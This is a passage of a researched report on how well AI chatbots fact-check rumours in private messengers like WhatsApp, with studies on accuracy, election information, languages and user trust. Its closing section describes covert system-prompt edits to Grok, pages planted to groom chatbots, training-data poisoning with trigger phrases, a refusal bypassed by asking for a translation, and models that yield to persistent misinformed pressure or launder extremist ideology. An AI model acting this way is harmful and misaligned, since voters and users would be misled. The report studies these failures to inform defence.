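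Some disagreements aren't mistakes. One fact-checker may rate a claim "half true" and another "misleading" because the claim is technically correct but leaves something out. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) note in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* that fact-checkers have no common standard for such labels, and they had to convert the labels of many organisations into five categories before testing any models.

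Agreement with fact-checkers can also overstate an assistant's accuracy. An assistant that finds a published fact-check online and repeats its verdict will match the fact-checkers even when they are wrong, and the match is little evidence of how it would handle a new rumour. In research by Wack and others, AI models rejected 93% of the false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the others (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles on them. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to correct their answers about some AI-generated images of the Earth, but two other Gemini models still gave the wrong answer.

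The choice of claims matters even more. Fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of verdicts across 39 organisations were "true". At PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, 11% were "true" or "mostly true". A program that never rated anything true would match 92% of the 39 organisations' verdicts on whether a claim was true, but its specificity would be zero. On the posts that people ask Grok about, it would be wrong about half the time.

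PolitiFact's archive is a common source of test questions. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from the archive. Giving the models a curated database of evidence helped most. But most of the claims were older than the test, so the models might do worse on breaking news, such as a rumour on the eve of an election.

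Finally, a single agreement rate counts every mistake the same. A checker that agrees 80% of the time may be calling true messages false or letting false ones pass, and the break-even rule depends on which kind of mistake it makes. Tests that report sensitivity and specificity separately would be more useful, but few published tests do.

### Tests with known falsehoods

A different kind of test gives chatbots claims that researchers know to be false and counts how often the chatbots challenge them. This measures sensitivity but not specificity.

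For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, they wrote a neutral question that asked whether something had happened and a leading question that assumed it had. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to the six chatbots that Americans use most, including Meta AI, and compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks.

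The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. A debunking had to open with a correct reply, analyse the claim accurately and reach the right conclusion. According to Abu-Fadel, 12 of the 180 answers (7%) did not challenge the narrative at all. Nearly a fifth were muddled. The first page of results from ordinary search engines failed more often, in 18 of 120 cases (15%), but NPR had to judge search pages by a different standard. It counted a failure when every relevant link repeated the falsehood.

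Meta AI gave one of the muddled answers when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and someone checking a forwarded message on a phone might well stop reading before that.

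Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of these questions right would be "ecstatic". He also recommends asking a chatbot to recheck the evidence after its first answer, because the second answer is usually better. A messenger could build this second attempt into its assistant, though answers would take a few seconds longer.

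The result looks better than earlier ones. In NewsGuard's own monitor, ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year before, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Chatbots may have improved since, but the two tests used different questions, so we can't tell from them by how much. Google objected that NPR's questions were unusual and don't represent normal use.

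Assistants can also be compared with Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write on X. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading. That is close to the quarter of answers that fell short in NPR's test, though the volunteers' notes can also be wrong.

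*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) to follow up an earlier one by the BBC, found worse results for ordinary questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
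| Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions | 31% |
| Major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information | 20% |

The EBU found some improvement on the BBC's results from earlier that year. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. These figures are not rates of false verdicts, since an answer that correctly told the brother when the polls close but credited the wrong newspaper would count among the 45%. The 20% is more relevant to fact-checking, but it is now over a year old.

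### Questions about voting

Answers to questions about how to vote can be checked without relying on fact-checkers' opinions, because election authorities publish the right answers. These answers are also what the brother needs to know.

A test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good examined seven chatbots before the American midterm elections of November 2026. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers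 about elections.

If 86% of an assistant's answers are right, its answers do more good than harm as long as a wrong one does less than about six times the damage that a right one prevents. If one answer in three is wrong, the limit falls to two times. A voter who could find polling hours on an official website in a minute gains little from a chatbot's right answer but may miss the chance to vote because of a wrong one, so even a 14% error rate looks too high.

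The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, got similar results. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of the answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. ISD judged that 12% could seriously mislead voters and affect their ability to vote. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November 2026, a day late. Muse Spark was the model behind Incognito Chat when Meta launched it, so a WhatsApp user who asked the most private version of the assistant could have received the same kind of answer.

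Broader questions about elections produced more errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. An answer with one wrong detail can still give the right verdict on a rumour, so the share of misleading verdicts was probably lower.

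### Other languages

WhatsApp's users write in far more languages than most tests cover. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, put the same ten pro-China falsehoods to 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 24% of their English answers and 33% of their Mandarin answers. Those figures cover neutral and leading questions, but not a third set in which testers deliberately tried to get falsehoods out of the chatbots.

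Meta AI had the widest gap, repeating falsehoods in 2 of 20 answers in English (10%) and 5 of 20 in Mandarin (25%). With so few answers, the gap for a single chatbot could easily be chance. The overall difference is more reliable because it is based on 220 answers in each language. Three of the chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, did worse in English. Lin and Blachez tested some old models, such as Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

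They attribute the overall gap to the sources chatbots find. State media dominate the Mandarin-language web, so a chatbot that searches in Mandarin finds more of their claims. When Mistral's assistant was asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, it found no credible evidence. In Mandarin it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Making a model more fluent in Mandarin would therefore not close the gap by itself.

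The test covering the most languages is by Saju and colleagues, who ran five models on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, from English and Portuguese to Assamese and Khmer. They report significant weaknesses in languages with less representation in the data. Across all the models, claims stated as facts also led to more errors than claims expressed as opinions. Assistants may therefore be more likely to make mistakes when checking messages like "Polling stations close at noon tomorrow", which are stated as facts.

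The five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are at least two years old, and chatbots that search the web have replaced them. NPR's recent test and Wack and Warren's keyword search for people's questions to Grok were both only in English. There is much less evidence about how well current assistants check claims in Hindi, Telugu or Hausa, whose speakers depend on WhatsApp at least as much as Americans do.

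### Models small enough for a phone

Saju and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much accuracy users give up for privacy. GPT-4o, which runs only on servers, had an accuracy of 73.31% but declined to classify 43% of the claims. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 62.73% and declined to classify 10.36%. Once compressed, it can run on a powerful phone, though it has more than twice as many parameters as the model Apple built into its phones.

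GPT-4o declined to classify 43% of the claims, so its 73% accuracy must refer only to the claims it classified. If the same is true of Llama, the results for every 100 claims are as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 33 | 10 |

The small model gave 14 more right answers than GPT-4o and 18 more wrong ones. By the scoring used above, GPT-4o is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about 80% as much harm as a right one does good. The small model might be preferable for someone who only wants a hint and will look further.

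Newer small models are probably better than Llama 3.1, and a phone can give its model a list of recent fact-checks. Checking every incoming message is a harder test. If Llama correctly classified 63% of both the true and the false messages in the example of a million, it would give 6,300 right warnings and 366,300 wrong ones, a precision of under 2%. Even if nine in ten messages contained no claim and the model skipped them all, about five of every six warnings would be wrong.

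## What people do with the verdicts

A correct verdict helps, and a wrong one does harm, only if the person who gets it believes it and acts on it. The brother could learn from an assistant that polling stations close at eight and still forward the caption to his cousins in case it is true.

Researchers have tested how people respond to verdicts mostly with news headlines and public posts, and much less often with messages on WhatsApp.

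### Six months of fact-checks in South Africa

Africa Check and a team of researchers sent South African WhatsApp users three fact-checks every two weeks for six months. The team recruited people through Facebook advertisements between October 2020 and September 2021 and randomly assigned them to a control group, which got no fact-checks, or to one of four formats: a text message with a one-sentence summary of each fact-check and a link, a podcast of 6 to 8 minutes, a shorter version of the podcast, or a version with added sympathy for people who had believed a rumour out of fear or concern for their family. Of the 8,947 people who qualified, 4,543 completed the final survey, and dropout was similar in all groups.

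To encourage recipients to pay attention, the researchers also gave about 83% of them monthly quizzes about the fact-checks and paid them more if they got most answers right. The other recipients and the control group had quizzes about popular culture. The results below compare people who had the fact-check quizzes with the control group.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to questions about recent fact-checks | From about 40% to 50% |
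| Telling true stories from false ones | +0.06 standard deviations |
| Scepticism about conspiracy theories | +0.11 standard deviations |
| Trust in social media other than WhatsApp | −0.08 standard deviations |
| How often people try to verify what they read | No significant change |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. A gain of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 52nd percentile, a very small improvement. But Africa Check had not covered any of the stories or conspiracy theories in these tests, so people had learned something general about spotting falsehoods. They became more doubtful of false stories without becoming more doubtful of true ones.

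The plain text messages worked at least as well as the podcasts, although people clicked only about 11% of the links. Recipients of the texts or the sympathetic podcast also said they shared social media content slightly less often, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

People who got the fact-checks with the popular-culture quizzes hardly improved at telling true from false. The effect in ordinary use would probably be closer to theirs, because a messenger or fact-checker can't pay its users to read corrections. The trial also sent everyone the same fact-checks, whether or not they had asked for them, so it can't show whether someone who sends a rumour to a tipline believes the reply.

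### Fewer rumours in Brazil, but the same beliefs

In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues tested whether people would be better informed if false messages never reached them. In the weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, they had WhatsApp users go without the pictures, videos and audio that carry much of the information on the app there. More than 700 people took part, according to *Reducing exposure to misinformation*, an article from CSMaP, the New York University research centre behind the trial.

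Participants who gave up multimedia saw significantly fewer of the false rumours that were circulating widely. But their beliefs did not become significantly more accurate, and they were no less politically polarised.

This is discouraging for anyone who expects automatic warnings to change an election, since even the best warning system would do little more than make false messages harmless. But the trial could easily have missed a small effect. If it had two equal groups of 350, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.2 standard deviations, more than three times the improvement in telling true from false in South Africa. It also removed true pictures and videos along with false ones, and lasted only a few weeks. Average beliefs about an election are also a poor measure of the harm from a hoax like the sister's, which could make someone lose their vote if they believed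 it for a single afternoon.

### Corrections from other users

In a family chat, the most likely correction is a short reply from a relative. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test, though it used public Facebook posts instead of private messages. In March 2021 the researchers showed 3,000 people, 1,000 each in Brazil, India and Britain, nine real posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw only the posts. A second also saw user comments debunking four of the false posts, and a third saw the same comments with a link to a news organisation's fact-check.

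Participants rated each claim's accuracy and their willingness to share the post from 0 to 3. The table shows how much the corrections lowered the ratings of false posts.

| | Accuracy, comment only | Accuracy, comment with link | Sharing, comment only | Sharing, comment with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Brazil | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| India | 0.08 | 0.16* | 0.07 | 0.17* |

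Only the two results with an asterisk were statistically significant. Across the three countries, the comments with links did not do significantly better than those without.

The British participants had little room to improve, since the percentages that Altay and colleagues report imply that they rated the false posts at about 0.85 out of 3 even without a correction, compared with about 1.5 in India. In all three countries the commenter was a stranger, and participants could not open the link. A brother's reply might be either more or less persuasive to his relatives than a stranger's, because they know him.

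Bots like Auntie Meiyu correct some messages in a group and stay silent about the rest. Earlier research on warning labels found that people may take unlabelled falsehoods to be true. The experiment by Altay and colleagues gives some reassurance, because they found no significant change in belief in the two false posts they left uncorrected, or in the true ones.

People who correct others also risk a hostile reaction. In a comparison of 100 corrections on X, half written by users themselves and half made by calling on Grok, 72% of the users' own corrections drew at least one personal attack within a day, compared with none of those made through Grok. The people who called on Grok may have differed from the others in ways that explain part of this gap, but the result fits the idea that a bot could help relatives avoid a quarrel.

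### A mock WhatsApp chatbot in Singapore

Lim and Perrault (2024), in *Fact Checking Chatbot*, tested whether people's trust in a verdict depends on its source. They showed 527 Singapore residents pictures of a WhatsApp conversation in which a chatbot labelled news headlines true or false. Each participant judged 16 headlines, and the chatbot credited its labels to the government, *The Straits Times* newspaper, an AI system or nobody. Half the labels were deliberately wrong.

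Participants followed correct labels 71% of the time and wrong ones 53% of the time, so their accuracy on wrongly labelled headlines was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

| Source of the label | How often participants followed it | Trust in this source, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 68% | 4.51 |
| Newspaper | 61% | 5.01 |
| No source given | 61% | Not asked |
| Government | 58% | 5.45 |

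The participants said they trusted the government most and AI least, but they followed the AI's labels most and the government's least. Lim and Perrault suggest that people saw the government as an interested party, since many of the headlines concerned its policies, and saw a computer as neutral. Because people followed the AI labels most, those labels were the most helpful when they were right and the most harmful when they were wrong.

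The experiment can't show whether the chatbot improved people's judgement overall, because every headline had a label. Participants also looked at pictures of what seemed to be someone else's chat, and people who have typed a question themselves may think harder about the answer.

### ChatGPT's verdicts in 2023

In an early experiment with a real AI model, ChatGPT recognised nearly all the false headlines, but people who read its answers judged headlines no better than people who did not. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. In March 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5, which newer models have long since overtaken, whether each headline was likely to be true.

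| ChatGPT's answer | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The AI fact-checker detected false headlines with 90% sensitivity and 82% precision, but it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. Seeing ChatGPT's answers lowered it by 4.5 percentage points, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. When people could choose whether to see the answers, discernment fell by 0.3 points. The answers did not significantly change people's discernment in what they were willing to share either.

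Some of ChatGPT's answers made people's beliefs less accurate. Belief in the true headlines it called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. The second figure comes from just two headlines, so it may reflect those headlines more than the effect of uncertainty in general.

Another group read fact-checks written by a person, and their discernment rose by 18 points for belief and 9 for sharing, nearly all because they believed and shared more true headlines. This doesn't show how AI compares with working fact-checkers, because a member of the research team wrote the checks, every one was right, and each commented on the publisher's reputation. DeVerna and colleagues also added this group a year later, at the request of reviewers, so they did not assign people at random between it and the ChatGPT groups. The result suggests what a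 perfect checker could achieve.

### Newer chatbots with a political slant

Newer models can search the web and give a clear answer far more often. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One version searched only left-leaning news sites and took a liberal point of view, while the other searched only right-leaning sites and took a conservative one. Both had to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible.

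Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, asked a chatbot about each one, and then rated their trust again. In one study, 412 people used both chatbots, and in the other, 293 people picked one. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | Chatbots assigned | Chatbot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
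| True headline, chatbot said "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, chatbot said "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, chatbot said "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot said "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, chatbot said "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it. Leaving aside the "Unverifiable" answers, such a chatbot raises trust in true headlines on average only if more than

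0.96 / (0.93 + 0.96) = 51%

of its verdicts on them are right. For false headlines, the same calculation gives 0.45 / (0.78 + 0.45), or 37%. Both chatbots were well above these limits, with between 80% and 91% of their verdicts correct, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headline was true.

The chatbots' political slant made little difference. People trusted a false headline less after either chatbot called it false, even when they saw the chatbot as on the other political side. The slant mattered only for true headlines that went against people's politics. In the study with assigned chatbots, people were less easily persuaded to trust these when the chatbot also seemed politically distant.

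These figures probably overstate what would happen outside an experiment. Every participant had to question the chatbot about every headline. No comparison group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some people may have changed their answers because being asked again seemed to call for a change.

### Why the results differ

Model quality explains a good part of the gap between the two experiments. ChatGPT 3.5 gave a definite verdict on only 7 of the 20 true headlines, and 4 of those 7 verdicts were wrong. It was right in 43% of these verdicts, below the 51% that the later chatbots would have needed. A model that gives no definite verdict on most true news also can't provide the confirmation that helped people most in the group with human fact-checks.

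The two experiments also conflict on uncertain answers. ChatGPT's uncertain answers raised belief in false headlines, while the verdict "Unverifiable" lowered trust in them. This may be because ChatGPT often began with a phrase like "It is possible that", which a reader can take as mild support, whereas "Unverifiable" sounds like a warning. In the study with assigned chatbots, "Unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines too. An assistant that declines to judge the sister's caption therefore still affects what her brother believes, which is another reason for it to send him to the election authority's website.

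Whether people choose to see a verdict matters at least as much. When DeVerna and colleagues made ChatGPT's answers optional, about half the participants opened nearly all of them and the other half opened only a few. Those who opened an answer that correctly called a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who did not open it. The answers are very unlikely to have caused this. People may have opened them to confirm what they already thought, then ignored them.

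People's choice of chatbot tends to follow their politics. In the second study by He and colleagues, participants had to use a chatbot but could pick which one. Of the liberals, 88.8% picked the left-leaning one, and 64.2% of the conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Renault and colleagues found a similar division on X, where people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. WhatsApp users have less choice, since Meta AI is the only assistant built into the app.

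An assistant's name can also matter. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity. This may be because Grok's owner, Elon Musk, is a prominent political figure. The slanted chatbots may have done so well because they had no famous name for people to like or dislike.

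AI corrections can influence Republicans. *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (LSE USAPP blog, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans used a simulated social media feed with posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues ran two experiments in which an AI model discussed election fraud with a total of 1,802 Republicans who believed in it. Answering each person's particular claim reduced their confidence in it more than a plain statement that it was wrong, and the firmest believers changed the most.

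A conversation can therefore do more than a label or a one-line comment, which may be why the short corrections in Brazil, India and Britain achieved so little. However, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports three experiments in which talking to an AI model could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. The participants were unsure of the theory, and researchers told the model to argue either for or against it. A later correction undid the increase in belief.

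All these AI experiments compare people who saw a verdict with people who didn't, or the same people before and after seeing one. In a messenger, the number of people who see a verdict may matter more than how well it persuades them. Suppose that 1,000 people receive the false caption and 400 believe it. If 5% of the believers ask an assistant, it answers correctly nine times in ten, and half of those who get the right answer accept it, then 9 people change their minds. An automatic warning that reached all 400 and persuaded only one in ten would change 40. These numbers are invented, but requested checks probably lose most people because they never ask, and the experiments that required everybody to read the verdict skipped that step.

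### Trials of WhatsApp chatbots in Benin and Brazil

Two trials from 2026 should bring the evidence closer to real use. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (2026), a trial registration by Eke and colleagues, covers about 3,000 university students in Benin around the presidential election of 12 April. The researchers planned to assign 1,000 students to each of three groups. One gets nothing, one gets a general-purpose AI chatbot on WhatsApp, and one gets that chatbot plus AskVera, a fact-checking chatbot. Students can use the tools as much as they like between 2 April and 15 May, though quizzes with rewards encourage them to use the tools.

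Comparing the last two groups will show what a dedicated fact-checker adds to an ordinary assistant. The researchers will measure political knowledge, trust in institutions, turnout and choice of candidate, and will use logs to track how much people used the chatbots. The trial runs until June 2027, and its registration contains no results. With 1,000 people per group, it can reliably detect differences of about 0.13 standard deviations, so it would probably miss an effect as small as the 0.06 found in South Africa.

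The Brazilian trial, planned for the October 2026 elections, tests persuasion more than verdicts. According to the University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026), people who distrust the electoral authorities will have short conversations with an AI on WhatsApp. The AI will use techniques such as motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people examine their own reasons, rather than telling them they are wrong. The researchers want to know whether this weakens conspiracy beliefs and raises trust in elections. The university's project description reports no findings.

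### Effects that nobody has measured in private chats

None of these experiments followed an actual false message through an encrypted chat. Participants judged headlines and posts from publishers or strangers, while the brother has to decide whether his sister is wrong. He may be reluctant to accept an AI assistant's verdict over what she told him.

The experiments also don't show what he does next. He could tell the family group, write to his sister alone, or keep the answer to himself. Researchers asked people what they would share or how often they shared things, but did not observe them forwarding messages. DeVerna et al. and He et al. recorded people's reactions only during the experiment, so their results can't show whether a corrected belief lasts until polling day.

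Automatic warnings are even less well understood. Altay and colleagues put unrequested corrections under Facebook posts, not in private chats. There seems to be no published trial of a phone that warns people about a debunked picture in a private chat, so there are no figures on how many would stop before forwarding it or how soon they would ignore the warnings after a few false alarms.

Encryption makes such trials harder, but not impossible. WhatsApp already collects approximate totals of how users respond to its scam alerts without learning what any one person did. It could offer a fact-checking tool to a random half of the people who agree to take part, and compare the total number of messages each half forwards. To learn which of those messages were false, researchers would need volunteers willing to share some of their chats, and consent from the other people in those chats.

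## How an assistant can become an unreliable judge, and who could correct it

An accuracy rate is an average, so an assistant that answers 86% of questions correctly might make its mistakes at random, or it might make most of them about one party, one language or one town. The rate also doesn't show whether someone caused the errors, or whether anybody would find out about them.

### One mistake for everyone

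Suppose 1,000 people receive the caption about polling stations and each asks a different fact-checker. If each checker independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 people will get a wrong answer, and the number will nearly always be between 80 and 120. If all 1,000 instead ask one assistant that gives everyone the same answer and is wrong about one claim in ten, there is a 10% chance that all of them get a wrong answer and a 90% chance that nobody does. The average is 100 wrong answers in both cases, but the single assistant is more dangerous in an election, because 1,000 people in one town who believe the same false closing time could decide a local seat.

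Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If five relatives ask five independent checkers, each right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 94%

If all five relatives ask the same assistant and get the same answer, the probability stays at 80%. They may also feel surer than they should, since five matching answers look like confirmation.

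Real assistants are less uniform than this, because their answers depend on the wording of the question and partly on chance. Different assistants also make different mistakes (Grok and Perplexity often disagree), so asking a second one gives some protection.

Tiplines can repeat an error too, since they send a stored fact-check to everyone who forwards the same message. But the fact-check is public, so an outsider can spot the mistake, and the tipline has a record of which numbers received it and can send them a correction. An assistant that keeps no record of its answers can't send corrections to the people who received a wrong one.

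### Who writes the assistant's instructions

The company that runs an assistant gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the model processes before each question. Changing one line of the prompt can change the answers every user gets.

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has had this problem more than once. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said an employee had added it without approval, and removed it. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and started publishing Grok's prompts. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and removed the instructions it blamed for the posts.

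Users caught all three cases quickly because Grok answers in public, where thousands of people can compare its replies. If someone made a similar change to an assistant in private chats, each user would see only their own answers and might take an odd one for an ordinary mistake.

Publishing the prompt helps, but outsiders can't tell whether the published version is the one in use. Meta's sealed servers could in principle let phones verify this, if the fingerprint that the phone checks covered the prompt as well as the software. A company can also influence answers by training the model differently or changing which websites it searches. A report from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, included in a digest by the disinformation research group EU DisinfoLab, found that every AI-generated news answer involves a hidden editorial choice of sources.

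An assistant's operator may also have a stake in its answers. A WhatsApp user who wants to check the viral message about Meta AI reading private chats would probably ask Meta AI. The message is mostly false, so an accurate answer suits Meta. A true rumour that embarrassed the company would be a better test of the assistant's reliability.

### Material planted for chatbots to find

People outside the company can influence answers by publishing pages for chatbots to pick up. An assistant that searches the web may find such a page while answering, and can then cite it. The page may also end up in the data that a company uses to train its next model, whose answers won't show where the claim came from. Operators can block a bad website from searches in a day, but a false claim that a model has learned is much harder to remove.

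Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published about a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. The reports totaled more than half a million words. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, an advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. *The Guardian* called the site an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments.

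This shows that governments think the method is worth paying for, but not that it works, since nobody has published a comparison of chatbots' answers before and after the site appeared.

The effect seems to depend on how much else the assistant can find. One planted page will probably change nothing if it is among ten about a country's polling hours, eight of them from election authorities and news organisations. But if the only two pages about a village official's arrest are both fake, the assistant has nothing to check them against. Microsoft researchers call such gaps data voids. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, says the problem lies in these less visible subjects, where few credible outlets report, fact-checkers seldom look, or coverage is split between languages. Its main example is a Russian campaign claiming that Ukrainian officials had stolen Western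 aid to buy villas and yachts.

The results of Wack and others fit this explanation, since the models they tested rejected false narratives more often when a certified fact-checker had covered them. Publishing a fact-check therefore protects people who never read it. But fact-checkers are least likely to have covered local rumours in small languages, which are common in family chats.

Anthropic has warned that attackers can affect a model by adding a small, fixed number of documents to its training data, however large that data is. But its experiment taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Making a model give the wrong polling hours to anyone who asks would be a different and probably harder task.

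### The August 2026 audits

*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) compares work by NewsGuard, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) and Factiverse, a Norwegian company that makes AI tools for detecting claims. Only NewsGuard's audit measures how often chatbots repeat false claims. The other two examine weaknesses that a count of right and wrong verdicts would not show.

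Factiverse asked nine language models about conspiracy theories surrounding the attacks of 22 July 2011 in Norway, in which a far-right terrorist killed 77 people. The models got the facts right and refused openly malicious requests, but testers could get around a refusal to write an extremist slogan by asking the model to translate one. The models also tended to condemn the violence and then explain the ideology behind it in a way that made it sound reasonable, a pattern Factiverse calls "Reject, then Launder". EU DisinfoLab stresses that the models did not lack information here, although they might during breaking news.

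An accuracy test would probably count such an answer as correct because it rejects the false claim, but a reader might still think that the conspiracy theorists had a point.

ISD simulated conversations with ten chatbots and AI companions, moving the prompts step by step from curious questions about extremism to open support for it. The safeguards did not become meaningfully stronger as the prompts became more extreme. In a separate investigation, ISD asked four chatbots five questions about the war in Ukraine, and almost a fifth of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. An answer may legitimately cite such a source to report Moscow's position, but readers may not notice who is behind it.

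NewsGuard's latest quarterly check found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. The rate was 35% in August 2025, so they may have improved somewhat.

Jordaan concludes that chatbots usually withstand a single hostile or leading question, but often fail when someone patiently repeats a sympathetic version or asks a question that assumes a false claim. The University of Arizona's *Study* (2026) partly supports this. Researchers there tested seven models and found that they gave way to misinformed pressure and argument during a conversation, a weakness that single questions may not reveal.

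Most published accuracy figures come from single questions, so they may overstate accuracy in real conversations. Suppose an assistant tells the brother that polls close at eight, and he replies, "But my sister works for the council." A good assistant would say that the official closing time is still eight. A weak one might apologise and agree that the hours could have changed, which would give him an AI's support for the hoax.

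This complicates the advice to ask a chatbot twice. Asking it to recheck the evidence usually improves the answer, according to Mike Caulfield, but telling it that it is wrong may make the answer worse. The long conversations that persuaded some Republicans to give up beliefs about election fraud carry the same risk, because the model has more chances to give in the longer someone argues.

### Trust by party and brand

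Even an assistant that resists pressure can't correct people who distrust it. On X, Republicans favour Grok and Democrats favour Perplexity, and Americans' response to a fact-check from Grok depended on their party.

People have some grounds for suspecting that particular chatbots are biased. *The Repost* (2026), from the Australian university RMIT, describes two tests in Britain in which journalists asked five chatbots how to vote. In the first, three declined, Perplexity suggested the Liberal Democrats, and Grok recommended Reform, a right-wing party. In the second, by the BBC, all five gave advice. ChatGPT suggested Labour or the left-wing Welsh party Plaid Cymru, and Grok again recommended Reform. Grok also wrongly said immigration to Britain was at a "record high", and a Cambridge expert said the chatbot was echoing Reform and its supporters.

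Grok's answers to a few questions are weak evidence of a general bias. But a Labour voter who read about them could reasonably doubt Grok's verdict on a rumour about Labour, even if the verdict was right.

Most WhatsApp users have only one assistant, Meta's. More choice would help those who distrust Meta, but people might also pick the chatbot that shares their politics, as most participants did in the experiments by He and colleagues. Relatives who disagree about a forwarded message could then argue over which chatbot to believe.

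### Verdicts that nobody else sees

Researchers know a good deal about Grok's fact-checks because Grok posts them publicly. WhatsApp has no comparable public record. If Meta AI told 50,000 people the wrong election day, the only evidence would be on their phones and perhaps on Meta's servers, and outsiders would learn of it only if users posted screenshots.

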